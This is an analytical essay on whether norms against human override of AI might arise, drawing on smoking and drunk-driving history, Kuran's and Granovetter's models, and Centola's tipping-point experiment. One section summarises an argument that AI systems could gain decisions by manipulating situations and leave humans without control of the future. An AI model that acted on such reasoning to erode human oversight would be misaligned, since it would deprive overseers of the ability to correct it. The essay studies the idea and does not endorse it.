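# How moral norms could turn against keeping humans in control of AI decisions

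## The forecast, and how a moral norm changes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or recommend decisions that people used to make alone, such as how to steer a car or interpret a medical scan. Most proposals for governing these systems call for human oversight, in which a person monitors an AI's decisions and can stop or change them. Debate about oversight usually concerns whether it works and what it costs, but people could also object to it on moral grounds. If a machine makes fewer fatal mistakes than a person, someone who insists on deciding anyway exposes others to avoidable risk, and people may come to condemn them much as many now condemn drunk drivers.

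Such a rule would be a moral norm, which is a shared rule that people judge it wrong to break, not just unusual or unwise. Moral norms can change fast. Smoking near others, driving after drinking and refusing vaccines were once ordinary, but within a few decades many people came to condemn them. Whether insisting on human control could also come to be condemned depends on several separate claims.

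### Four premises

1. In some field, AI decides measurably better than people do.
2. Human decisions in that field cause third-party harm, meaning harm to people other than the one who decides.
3. People come to see deciding for oneself there as reckless, and therefore as wrong.
4. Courts, legislators, insurers and employers follow, and penalise those who hold out.

Accident and error statistics can in principle settle premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is a claim about moral psychology and accounts for most of the uncertainty. Premise 4 may not depend on it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably superior, existing malpractice law will require it as the standard of care, the conduct that a court expects of a reasonable professional. This wouldn't require anyone's disapproval, so the legal requirement could come before a change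 in moral opinion, or without one.

Parts of the forecast are more than a decade old. In a 2012 New Yorker essay, excerpted in the LessWrong post *“Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*, the psychologist Gary Marcus predicted that within two or three decades it might be illegal to drive your own car, and immoral even if it were legal, because of the risk to yourself and others. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that, under certain empirical conditions, driving a standard car would be morally on a par with driving drunk today. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard also hold that the ethical case for driverless vehicles has radical implications for transport.

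These works mostly concern what would be wrong, whereas the forecast is about what people will think is wrong. The philosophers might be right and never persuade the public, or the public might change its mind for poor reasons. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* comes closer to predicting moral change, warning that relying on machine decisions may alter our morality, perhaps irreversibly. But it is concerned with data-driven calculation replacing human judgment, not with people being blamed for continuing to use their judgment. The general version of the forecast, covering any field where the premises hold, does not seem to have an established statement and is best treated as a hypothesis.

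*A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, another LessWrong post, makes a directly rival forecast. It predicts stigma against AI itself, and especially against work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. According to the discussion there, almost every research field that became morally stigmatised had also offered society large benefits. If so, measurable superiority does not decide which side is stigmatised, which is a problem for anyone who rests the original forecast mainly on premise 1.

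### Three things people might condemn

"Keeping humans in control" covers different practices. A doctor might read a scan without running the diagnostic software. Another might run it and override its recommendation. A hospital might forbid any treatment until a human approves it, however good the software has become.

Blaming doctors for deciding without AI would leave human control mostly intact, since a doctor who consults the software can still make the final decision. Blaming them for overriding it would weaken that control more, because they would keep the formal authority to override but face social disapproval for using it. This may also be the easiest kind of blame to assign to a person, because an override leaves a record of what the software advised, what the person did instead and what happened to the patient. Any harm from requiring human approval comes through delays and errors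 spread over many cases. Blame for that harm would probably develop more slowly and fall on managers and legislators.

Scholars have already begun to argue against overrides and approval requirements. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk on AI governance, Himmelreich (2026) rejects human oversight on the ground that humans are bad at it. He argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI's advice less when it would help most. On his view, decision makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to defer, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. The argument is about competence and doesn't imply that overseers are bad people, but someone who knows about the weakness and keeps overriding the AI could easily be called reckless.

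*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is more permissive about when it is rational to defer to a more accurate system. It grants that irrational scepticism can lead a person to replace a better judgment with a worse one. But it treats an AI's output as a contributory reason, to be weighed with the rest of one's evidence, rather than as a replacement for thinking. On that view, a person can rationally depart from the AI's advice, and keeping people engaged also slows the decay of their expertise. A person who departs from the advice irrationally has reasoned badly but has not necessarily done anything morally wrong. The forecast also requires a reason to think the departure morally wrong, and harm to third parties is the obvious candidate.

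### Losing control with no norm at all

People could also lose control of decisions without anyone disapproving of anything. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024), whose primary author is Katja Grace, starts from the observation that human control of a car may soon become disadvantageous and rare, and extends the pattern to all uses of human judgment. ("X-risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential.) The steps are:

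1. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions.
2. Most decisions therefore go to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems also gain decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations.
4. With most decisions in AI hands, humans lose control of the future.
5. A future outside human control is bad by human values.

For this argument, AI could be superior to humans by thinking better, or just by being cheaper or faster. The argument closely resembles the thesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

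Stigma is social disapproval that lowers a person's standing because of what they do or are. It could affect people who are under little pressure from cost and competition, which weigh most on those who have rivals. A haulage firm that keeps human drivers loses contracts to one that doesn't, but a court, a ministry, a monopoly or a rich enthusiast can keep making decisions without AI for as long as they will pay for it. Stigma would also make delegation harder to reverse, because a rise in price gives a reason to stop to people who delegated to save money, but not to people who think human decisions are reckless.

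The main counterargument on the AI Impacts page is that people do not generally seem to become disempowered by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their will. This seems fair as long as owners feel free to overrule the software. A norm against overriding would make them feel less free to do so, even if the software stayed the same and manipulated no one. This is probably the moral forecast's most important addition to the competence argument.

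### From what people do to what people should do

Widespread use of AI would not by itself amount to a norm of this kind. Social psychologists, following Robert Cialdini, distinguish descriptive norms from injunctive ones. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) describe the first as what we think other people actually do, or "norms of is". Injunctive norms are what we think others approve of or believe people ought to do. For example, nearly everyone may navigate by phone, yet few people think worse of a driver who uses a paper map.

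The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri puts the distinction in terms of expectations. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do, sometimes with a penalty for not doing it. In Bicchieri's account a social norm exists where enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both expectations. Suppose nine radiologists in ten use an AI to read scans. The tenth is unusual. A social norm is at work only if radiologists believe that their colleagues think they ought to use it, and follow the rule partly for that reason. (Bicchieri reserves "moral" for rules that people follow whatever others do. The wider sense of moral norm used here covers any shared rule whose breach people judge wrong.)

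Descriptive norms still matter because they can help a moral norm change. Peters, in *Science Communication and the Problematic Impact of Descriptive Norms*, notes that many people tend to conform to what they believe others commonly do or think, so publishing a claim about behaviour can help make it true. For example, a headline that most doctors now follow the AI might lead a few more to do so.

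Paul Rozin's name for the further change, from common to obligatory, is moralization. *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) describes how morally neutral objects or activities acquire a moral component, turning preferences into values. According to Rozin's *The Process of Moralization* (1999), moralized things are more likely to attract attention from governments and institutions, make censure seem justified, lead people to look for supporting reasons and, in some cases, provoke disgust. Parents also pass moralized attitudes on to their children more effectively than preferences. If Rozin is right, premise 3 gives some support to premise 4, because institutions take more interest in what people have moralized.

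Researchers disagree about whether harm triggers the process. Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue* describes an experiment on sleep aids. Participants rated their moral attitudes, then read either that sleep aids increase traffic deaths by making drivers drowsy or that they reduce them by improving sleep. Both texts increased moralization. People who read about harm came to see using the aids as wrong, and people who read about prevention came to see it as praiseworthy. The result is unusually relevant to premise 2 because the harm fell partly on other road users. It also suggests that praise for delegating to AI could grow alongside blame for refusing, or before it.

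*Attitude Moralization*, a review drawing on two experiments and a field study, concludes instead that moralization is probably not rooted in perceptions of harm. Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues write that researchers know very little about moralization overall, including whether it happens suddenly or gradually. The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is therefore plausible, but current psychological evidence does not guarantee it.

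### Why nobody may see it coming

Norms can also shift without much warning. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the opposition from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran attributes such surprises to preference falsification, in which people publicly declare a preference that differs from the one they hold privately. They do this because others reward and punish them for what they say.

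In Kuran's model each person has a private preference *x* between 0 (the old order) and 1 (the new one), and must publicly back one side. Backing a side brings a reputational benefit that grows with the side's support, and a benefit from integrity that grows the closer the side is to *x*. If *S* is the share of people whom a person expects to back the new order, the two options are worth:

- old order: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
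- new order: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

Here *f* and *F* give the reputational benefits and *N* the benefit from integrity. To illustrate with numbers that are not Kuran's, suppose all the benefits rise one for one, and *f* and *F* start from the same level. A person then switches sides when *S* + *x* exceeds 1, so someone with a private preference of 0.7 keeps quiet until they expect more than 30% of people to back the change. If everyone has a private preference of 0.7, they all privately favour the new order, but their silence can last indefinitely. Any event that persuades them that 31% of people back the change will make them all switch.

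Something similar could be true of human oversight, which Himmelreich calls "a near-universal prescription" in AI governance. The agreement may well be sincere, but some doctors, engineers and officials might think that human sign-off leads to deaths and not want to be the first to say so.

However, preference falsification is an unreliable basis for a forecast, because we would observe the same public silence before a sudden change as we would if nobody were hiding anything. Sunstein's *Preference Falsification* (2025) applies the idea to the Arab Spring and to the elections of both Obama and Trump, which shows how widely it can be used, but these are all explanations after the fact. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used computer simulations to test Kuran's model as an explanation of why such cascades are possible but rare. Because they are rare, the fact that a norm could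 flip is only weak evidence that it will.

Kuran warns that once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, almost any writer can build a story in which it was bound to happen. It is similarly easy to forget that the changes in norms about smoking and drunk driving were once in doubt.

### Thresholds

In Kuran's account, each person switches at some level of expected support. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had built a general model from that idea in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

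Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 for openly condemning a surgeon who overrules an AI. The person with threshold 0 condemns the surgeon unprompted. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people have now condemned the surgeon, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 have.

If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 still acts, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two others to act first. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but participation falls from 100 people to one. A survey of average attitudes would find the two groups practically identical. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everyone to join: at every level *L* from zero up to one short of the whole group, more than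 *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or less. They also describe a group with a far stronger interest in acting, in which everyone has a threshold of 1 and nobody acts because nobody will go first.

We probably shouldn't take the knife edge very seriously, because Granovetter's model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko made people slightly erratic and let them drop out again. In their version, a person joins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))), where *T* is the person's threshold, *L* is the percentage already active and *m* sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, people depart from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. Each of the two people with threshold 2 in the stalled group would then have about a 45% chance of joining at the next step, so a single gap in the thresholds no longer reliably stops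 the process. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, most of the unpredictability disappeared. A little randomness could also start a cascade in groups that lacked enough instigators, and these effects grew with group size.

Macy and Evtushenko still accept Granovetter's broader point that a group can stay stuck in a pattern that does not match what its members want. For this forecast, the average person's opinion of AI judgment may matter less than how many people would condemn a human decision when hardly anyone else had.

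### How large a minority it takes

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested part of this. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs. Both people in a pair saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how large the group was, but every group quickly settled on one name.

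The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, and varied the size of this committed minority from group to group. Minorities below 25% of the group, the largest of which was 21%, all failed to win over a majority. On average, only 6% of the ordinary participants in those groups were using the new name by the final round. Minorities of 25% or more succeeded every time, and between 72% and 100% of the ordinary participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

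The 25% figure is well known and easy to misuse. Centola and colleagues do not expect it to be universal. Earlier estimates ran from 10% to 40%, and in their own model the number rises when people remember more past interactions, though it stays well below half. The experiment also paid people to agree on a matter in which they had no prior stake, whereas people outside the laboratory have emotional commitments to the way they do things. The researchers' supplementary modelling suggests that a bias towards the existing convention raises the required minority only marginally, but this modelling used simulated actors.

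A larger limitation is that the experiment tested a convention, not a moral norm. Participants did not think it was immoral to call the face by another name. A minority that tells doctors or drivers they are endangering lives may persuade them, or may provoke resistance that the confederates in this study did not meet. The experiment supports the claim that a determined minority can overturn an established practice, but it does not provide a threshold at which people would start to condemn human control.

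The determined voice might be an AI. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people gave plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines after hearing a group do so. Its 165 participants considered moral dilemmas in three conditions: with answers from a social majority, with brief answers from an AI, and with AI answers plus explanations. The answers they were given always contradicted generally accepted moral norms. The results suggest that AI can sway moral judgments too. A system that gives millions of users the same answer about when to defer to machines would have some of the persistence of Centola's confederates. But changing someone's answer in an experiment is very different from changing what a society condemns, which has usually taken years of argument over real injuries and deaths.

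## Smoking: from ordinary habit to harm done to others

In 1997, Rozin called smoking the clearest current American case of moralization, in which a personal preference becomes an immoral activity. He attributed this change to the debate over passive smoking, or breathing in other people's smoke. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). Almost half of the British population smoked in the 1970s, as the MP Blackman recalls in *A smokefree UK is within our reach* (2026). Among British adults, the rate fell from 20.2% in 2011 to 9.8% in 2025, according to official figures in Xinhua's *Smoking rate in Britain falls to record low* (2026).

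Americans had tried to moralize smoking once before. The historian Allan Brandt (1990), in *The Cigarette, Risk, and American Culture*, describes an early twentieth-century movement that treated the moral and medical dangers of cigarettes as the same thing. Henry Ford blamed cigarettes for crime, and by the First World War about thirteen states had banned or regulated their sale. The movement failed, and yearly consumption per head rose from 49 cigarettes in 1900 to 4,318 in 1965. Smoking was therefore still fairly new as an ordinary habit in the 1960s, and it had survived a period of open condemnation that rested on weak evidence.

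### Harm to the smoker

In January 1964 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General (the government's chief spokesman on public health), presented a committee's review of some 7,000 publications on smoking. It found that male cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at a rate 1,000% higher than male non-smokers. Newspapers speculated that the tobacco industry would disappear. But as Brandt points out, the report contained no new research, and polls showed that most Americans already associated cigarettes with cancer. Congress responded in 1965 by requiring a mild warning on each packet. Twenty-five years after the report, 26% of adults still smoked.

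Nicotine is addictive, which explains part of the delay. The rest had more to do with the belief that smokers were risking only their own health. By the late 1970s, according to Brandt, the campaign against smoking had met a libertarian objection: "It's my body and I'll do with it as I please." Most people accepted that a government could inform smokers of the danger, but they saw restricting them as an intrusion.

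Evidence that smoking harms smokers led many people to quit for their own sake, but it didn't give anyone else a reason to call smoking wrong. The American smoking rate fell by about 16 percentage points in the 25 years after 1964 and by about 17 more in the following 36. Among college graduates it dropped from 28% to 18% between 1974 and 1985, before any official report on passive smoking, though among people without a degree it only fell from 36% to 34%.

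### Hirayama's study of non-smoking wives

That reason came largely from Takeshi Hirayama's *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, which the British Medical Journal published in 1981. In 1965 interviewers had asked nearly everyone aged 40 or over in 29 Japanese health districts about their habits, questioning husbands and wives separately. Hirayama used death certificates to follow the 91,540 non-smoking wives from 1966 to 1979, during which time 174 of them died of lung cancer.

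| Husband's smoking | Wives' lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Never or occasionally | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 18.1 | 2.08 |

The wives' risk of lung cancer rose with the amount their husbands smoked, as one would expect if the smoke was responsible. Hirayama also checked whether smokers' households were simply less healthy in general. Husbands' drinking was not significantly linked to their wives' risk of lung cancer, nor was husbands' smoking to wives' deaths from stomach or cervical cancer.

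Tobacco companies tried to discredit Hirayama's paper by commissioning a critique from the epidemiologist Nathan Mantel and building an advertising campaign on it that reached an estimated 80% of Americans (Ong and Glantz, *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*). Internal documents show that the industry's own scientists had meanwhile concluded that "Hirayama was correct".

About ten years later the companies paid for a rival study in Japan. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, Hong and Bero used internal documents to trace how a British American Tobacco scientist supervised it behind the scenes. The rival study tested the urine of 400 married women for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The tests indicated that 22 of the 106 women who said they had never smoked had been misclassified as nonsmokers.

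This criticism deserves an answer regardless of who paid for it. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so if some of Hirayama's "non-smoking" wives secretly smoked, they were more likely to have husbands who smoked, and he would have attributed some cancers to the husbands' smoking that the wives' own cigarettes had caused. *Passive smoking*, a 1986 assessment, raises the same problem. It also notes that everyone breathes some tobacco smoke, so the comparison group was never completely unexposed, which would make the measured risk too low. It puts the extra risk at 20–50%, well below the doubling Hirayama found for the wives of heavy smokers.

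Later estimates have mostly stayed in that range. Akiba and Kinjo (2020), in *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, cite a pooled Japanese estimate of 28% extra risk. Flor, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke*, combined 104 studies of lung cancer and estimated a 37% increase. But once they allowed for how much the studies disagreed, the plausible range ran from a 6% reduction to a near doubling, and they rated the evidence as weak. Their most cautious estimate was an increase of about 1% for lung cancer and 8% for heart disease, for which Hirayama had found no effect. They still consider second-hand smoke irrefutably harmful, judging by all nine diseases they examined. So Hirayama was probably right that second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer, but he probably overestimated the increase.

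The danger to bystanders was a small fraction of the danger to smokers, and researchers still argue about its size, yet it did more to justify condemning smoking. If the same holds for AI, an AI might only need to be modestly safer than a person before people start to blame the person, provided that somebody else bears the risk.

### From evidence to bans

By 1986 researchers had completed 13 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer. The Surgeon General's report that year concluded that "involuntary smoking causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers". The number of American communities with laws against smoking in public places rose from 90 in 1985 to 320 by mid-1988, and in early 1990 smoking ended on almost all domestic flights. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces in 1995 and extended the ban to bars in 1998. Ireland followed with a national ban in 2004,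 Scotland in 2006, and the rest of the UK in 2007.

Brandt quotes the epidemiologist Michael Martin on why this worked: many people will accept an enormous risk for themselves, but few will tolerate even a small one imposed by others. The libertarian reply no longer helped, because smokers were now affecting other people's bodies. *The Case against a Smoker's License* makes this point with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Smoke-free laws fitted that principle, so even a change as large as Ireland's won broad consent, and the industry's complaints of "health fascism" were easy to rebut.

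It is less certain whether the evidence caused the condemnation. Minnesota required non-smoking areas in many public places in 1975, six years before Hirayama's paper, so some people already wanted protection from smoke they found unpleasant. *The Moralization of Cigarette Smoking in the United States* (Rozin and Singh, 1999) linked moral objections to smoking with disgust at it, but that link doesn't show which came first. Perhaps the health studies gave people who already disliked smoke a reason that everyone else had to take seriously. This would fit Feinberg and colleagues' doubts about whether moralization starts from perceptions of harm. It would also mean that accident statistics alone may not turn people against human decisions they don't already resent.

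The law has since moved beyond protecting bystanders. From 1 January 2027 it will be illegal in the UK to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become. According to NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), the law aims to protect future generations from the harms of smoking, and around 83% of smokers start in their teens. The ban does not cover vapes, and its penalties apply to sellers and to adults who buy tobacco for someone covered by the ban.

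Other countries are considering similar bans:

- Ireland's government was weighing one in August, according to The Irish Times' *New law could see young people barred from buying vapes and cigarettes* (2026).
- In France a parliamentary committee has adopted an amendment for one, as reported in Génération sans tabac's *En France, la commission des affaires sociales adopte l’interdiction générationnelle*.
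- Campaigners want one in Canada, as The Canadian Press (2026), in *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal*, reported.

New Zealand passed such a law in 2022 and repealed it in 2024, before the sales ban began. In *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, Bentley (2026) objects that these bans undermine adult freedom and take no account of the failures of prohibition.

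Bentley's objection is much like the one that stalled the campaign in the 1970s, but legislators now give it less weight. One reason is that a 1988 Surgeon General's report on addiction made smoking look less like a free choice. Another is probably that smokers are now a small minority. A norm that began as a way to protect others from harm has made it easier to restrict people for their own good.

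### Denormalization and the dispute over stigma

Campaigners deliberately encouraged this change. Tobacco denormalization covers policies meant to reinforce the idea that tobacco use is not mainstream or normal. *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*, a Norwegian study, dates the strategy to the late 1990s, when it was meant to counter the tobacco industry's advertising and discredit both the industry and smoking. Its tools include indoor smoking bans, bans on smoking in cars that carry children, and rules against displaying cigarettes in shops. In the terms used earlier, these policies target a descriptive norm (what people think is usual) in the hope of shifting the injunctive one.

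The advocacy group Americans for Non-Smokers' Rights said openly that the movement had stumbled onto its best strategy, which was to change how society viewed tobacco use. *On the Stigmatization of Smokers by the Tobacco Control Movement* (2005) quotes the remark in a summary of work by Ronald Bayer and Jennifer Stuber. In *Tobacco control, stigma, and public health* (2006), Bayer and Stuber pointed out that the anti-tobacco movement was transforming society partly by stigmatizing smokers, even though AIDS had taught public health workers that stigma drives people away from help and undermines prevention. They asked whether this was troubling.

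Some evidence suggests that moral pressure helps people quit. *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* (Helweg-Larsen, 2014) followed representative samples of smokers in the United States and Denmark. Smokers who moralized smoking more later saw it as a greater personal risk and had stronger intentions to quit. The effects were clearest among the Danes, and only the Danes smoked less. In Denmark, moral disapproval seems to have worked partly by making smokers take the danger to themselves more seriously.

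Stigmatising smoking can also backfire. *Resistance to anti-smoking messages related to the higher smoking stigma*, a 2024 study, connects stigma with resistance to anti-smoking messages among Korean women, who face particularly heavy disapproval for smoking. In *As for stigma?*, a 2026 Australian interview study, one person said they wouldn't tell a neighbour they were going for lung cancer screening. Others defended the stigma, and one called it "a necessary evil".

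No one can really separate the effect of stigma on smoking from the effects of other changes. Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking*, lists taxes, price rises, bans and education campaigns alongside the change in social acceptability. Stigma probably reduced smoking overall and did most harm to those who didn't stop. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. smoking rate hits an all-time low* notes that these people are disproportionately poor and less educated in the United States. A stigma against deciding without AI could similarly harm people who can't afford a good system or have had bad experiences with one.

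### How far the analogy holds

Once smoking was seen as an addiction, smokers' reasons for continuing no longer counted for much. A doctor who overrules an AI can give reasons, and sometimes they are good ones. Himmelreich's argument that people misjudge which cases are difficult could have an effect like that of the 1988 addiction report, by suggesting that the doctor's confidence comes from misjudging the case. But the argument is about average performance, so it doesn't show that a particular doctor is wrong.

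Smoke is also physically unpleasant in a way that human decisions are not. Rozin suggests that moralization made people more annoyed by stinging eyes and more disgusted by ash, so everyday contact with smoke could keep reinforcing their disapproval. Smokers could also comply with the new rules by stepping outside, which made indoor bans much easier to accept, whereas a surgeon's decisions affect the patient wherever they are made.

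Tobacco companies lost money because of the new norm against smoking and fought it for decades. Their conduct also damaged their cause, and by 1990 Harvard and the City University of New York had decided to sell their tobacco holdings. No comparable industry defends human judgment, and AI companies would profit if people came to regard deciding for oneself as reckless. That norm could spread faster because companies would advertise in its favor, but their interest in it could equally make people suspicious. Hirayama worked at a national cancer institute with nothing to sell, and the tobacco companies hid their part in the rival study because they expected it to be more credible without them. Evidence that an AI outperforms doctors will often come from the company selling it, and may persuade fewer people as a result.

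The largest difference from smoking is that giving up human control could harm other people. People who stop making a kind of decision may lose the skill to make it and the ability to notice when the AI is wrong, and patients or passengers would suffer from that too. The harm principle worked so well against smoking because smoking harmed third parties and quitting did not, even if the smoker lost a pleasure. A defender of human control could also appeal to the principle, by arguing that the person who hands over the decision is the one putting others at risk.

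## Drunk driving: how unfitness to decide became a moral offence

Drunk driving is a closer parallel to refusing AI than smoking is, because the wrong lies in operating a machine with poor judgment. New Jersey outlawed it in 1906, and most American states had done the same by the mid-1930s. But after Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that ended in 1933, Americans showed an "enormous tolerance" for drunk driving, the historian Barron Lerner says in Columbia News' *Professor Advocates for Tougher Laws Against Drunken Driving*. Offenders could expect a small fine or a short licence suspension, according to The New York Review of Books, and juries often ignored the law. As late as 1981, the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's *The Culture of Public Problems* described an offence that, in one reviewer's words, "rarely carries social stigma".

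Prosecutors also struggled to prove the offence. The early laws banned driving "while intoxicated", so prosecutors had to convince the jury with a police officer's description of the driver's behaviour. *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* (Voas and Fell, 2011) traces how chemical tests of blood alcohol concentration replaced these descriptions. In 1939, Indiana became the first state to set a limit, according to *CDC Grand Rounds*. The limit was 0.15% (0.15 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood), almost twice the 0.08% that applies in most of the US today.

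### The Grand Rapids study

Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University, who had invented the Breathalyzer, led the study that tied blood alcohol to crash risk. *Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) describes the method. Between July 1962 and June 1963, the team tried to interview and breath-test drivers at every accident in Grand Rapids, Michigan, apart from slight ones that drivers reported later. To find drivers who faced similar risks but had not crashed, the team picked 2,000 of 27,000 earlier accidents at random, went to each location at the same hour and on the same day of the week, and stopped four passing drivers. More than 97% of these drivers co-operated. The team had trained its interviewers to avoid any suggestion of moral judgment.

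Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.10% were six to seven times as likely to cause an accident as sober drivers, and drivers at 0.15% were more than 25 times as likely, according to The 60s at 50's *February 4 1964 drinking and driving* (2014). Below about 0.04%, there was little or no extra risk.

Borkenstein did not know who had caused each collision, so he assumed that half of the drivers in multi-vehicle accidents were innocent. In *Grand Rapids Effects Revisited*, Krüger, Kazenwadel and Vollrath repeated the comparison in Germany in the 1990s, using police findings on who was responsible. Their risk curve was very similar to his, again reaching about 25 times the sober risk at a blood alcohol level of around 0.15%. They estimated that alcohol caused 65% of the accidents in which the responsible driver had been drinking, and about 11% of all accidents. The evidence against drunk drivers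 was therefore far stronger than that against passive smoking.

According to Krüger and colleagues, Borkenstein's curve became a basic argument for setting alcohol limits in several countries. Under a "per se" law, a driver above the limit is guilty however well they drove. Prosecutors no longer had to persuade jurors, many of whom presumably drank and drove themselves, that the driver had been drunk.

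But Norway had adopted a limit of 0.05% in 1936 and Sweden one of 0.08% in 1941, long before anyone had good evidence. As with smoking, the early push came largely from people who already disapproved, because both countries had strong temperance movements. One member of the Norwegian parliament claimed, apparently without any systematic data, that drunkenness caused at least 75% of accidents.

### Britain's breath tests

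Britain's Road Safety Act 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Police could demand a breath test after an accident or a moving traffic offence, or if they suspected that the driver had been drinking. The government had wanted random tests but dropped them after objections on civil liberties grounds. The main penalty was still a year's disqualification from driving, so the Act mostly changed the chance of conviction.

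The sociologist H. Laurence Ross evaluated the Act in *Law, Science and Accidents* (1973). He compared hours when many drivers have been drinking with hours when few have. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% between September and October 1967, when the Act came into force, but they hardly changed in weekday commuting hours. People drove as much as before and bought as much alcohol. They seem to have separated drinking from driving, although the law was unpopular even with many police officers and judges.

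The effect wore off within a few years. In the months before the Act, 32% of drivers killed in crashes were over the limit. The share fell to 20% in 1968 but had risen to 38% by 1975. Ross thought drivers had at first greatly overestimated their chance of being tested. In 1970 the police carried out about one test for every two million miles driven. Press coverage of the Act, much of it about loopholes, for a while kept drivers afraid of being caught, but they gradually learned how small the risk was.

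If drivers had come to think drink-driving was wrong, learning that the police rarely tested anyone should have mattered less. Moral opinion does seem to have changed later. *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain* (Snortum, 1990) found substantial improvement over the 1970s and 1980s, and tentatively attributed it to some combination of legal threat, public education and moral persuasion. Annual drink-drive deaths fell from 1,640 in 1979 to about 200, according to the Department for Transport's *Life-saving drink drive law turns 50* (2017). A court ruling or insurance rule that made people defer to AI might similarly change their behaviour quickly, but without moral support the change would probably last only as long as someone enforced the rule.

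### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in 1980, after a driver killed her 13-year-old daughter, who was walking to a church carnival in California. The driver was a repeat offender who had left jail two days earlier, according to MADD's *Cari Lightner*. An officer warned Lightner not to expect the driver to go to jail for the crash. The biographical entry *Lightner, Candy* notes that he still had a valid licence.

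The Grand Rapids figures were by then 16 years old, so *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem* treats the events of the early 1980s as a change in how Americans interpreted accidents, not in the underlying facts. A study summarised by The Communication Initiative goes further and claims that hardly anyone saw drinking and driving as a major social problem before MADD. This is clearly too strong for Britain or Scandinavia, but it fits the leniency of American courts. MADD showed the public a named victim and a culprit whom the courts had already let go.

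Voas and Fell associate the movement with a large rise in media coverage and a fivefold increase in drink-driving bills in state legislatures. In 1984 Congress also threatened to withhold highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, and by 1988 every state had complied, according to *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities*. In 1995 Congress used the same threat to spread zero-tolerance laws, which ban people under 21 from driving after drinking almost any alcohol. *Preventing Impaired Driving* reports that the share of young drivers' fatal crashes that happened at night and involved a single vehicle (the type most likely to involve alcohol) fell 20% more in the first eight states with such laws than in eight nearby states.

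### The designated driver

By the late 1980s the movement had temporarily lost momentum, according to a Harvard Business School case study excerpted by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In 1988 the public health school's Center for Health Communication launched a campaign to import the designated driver from Scandinavia, where one member of a group stays sober and drives the others home. All the major Hollywood studios and the three big television networks took part, and characters in shows such as *Cheers* and *The Cosby Show* mentioned the idea. The centre's research director told The Harvard Crimson, in *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program*, that the centre hoped for "a fundamental shift in social norms".

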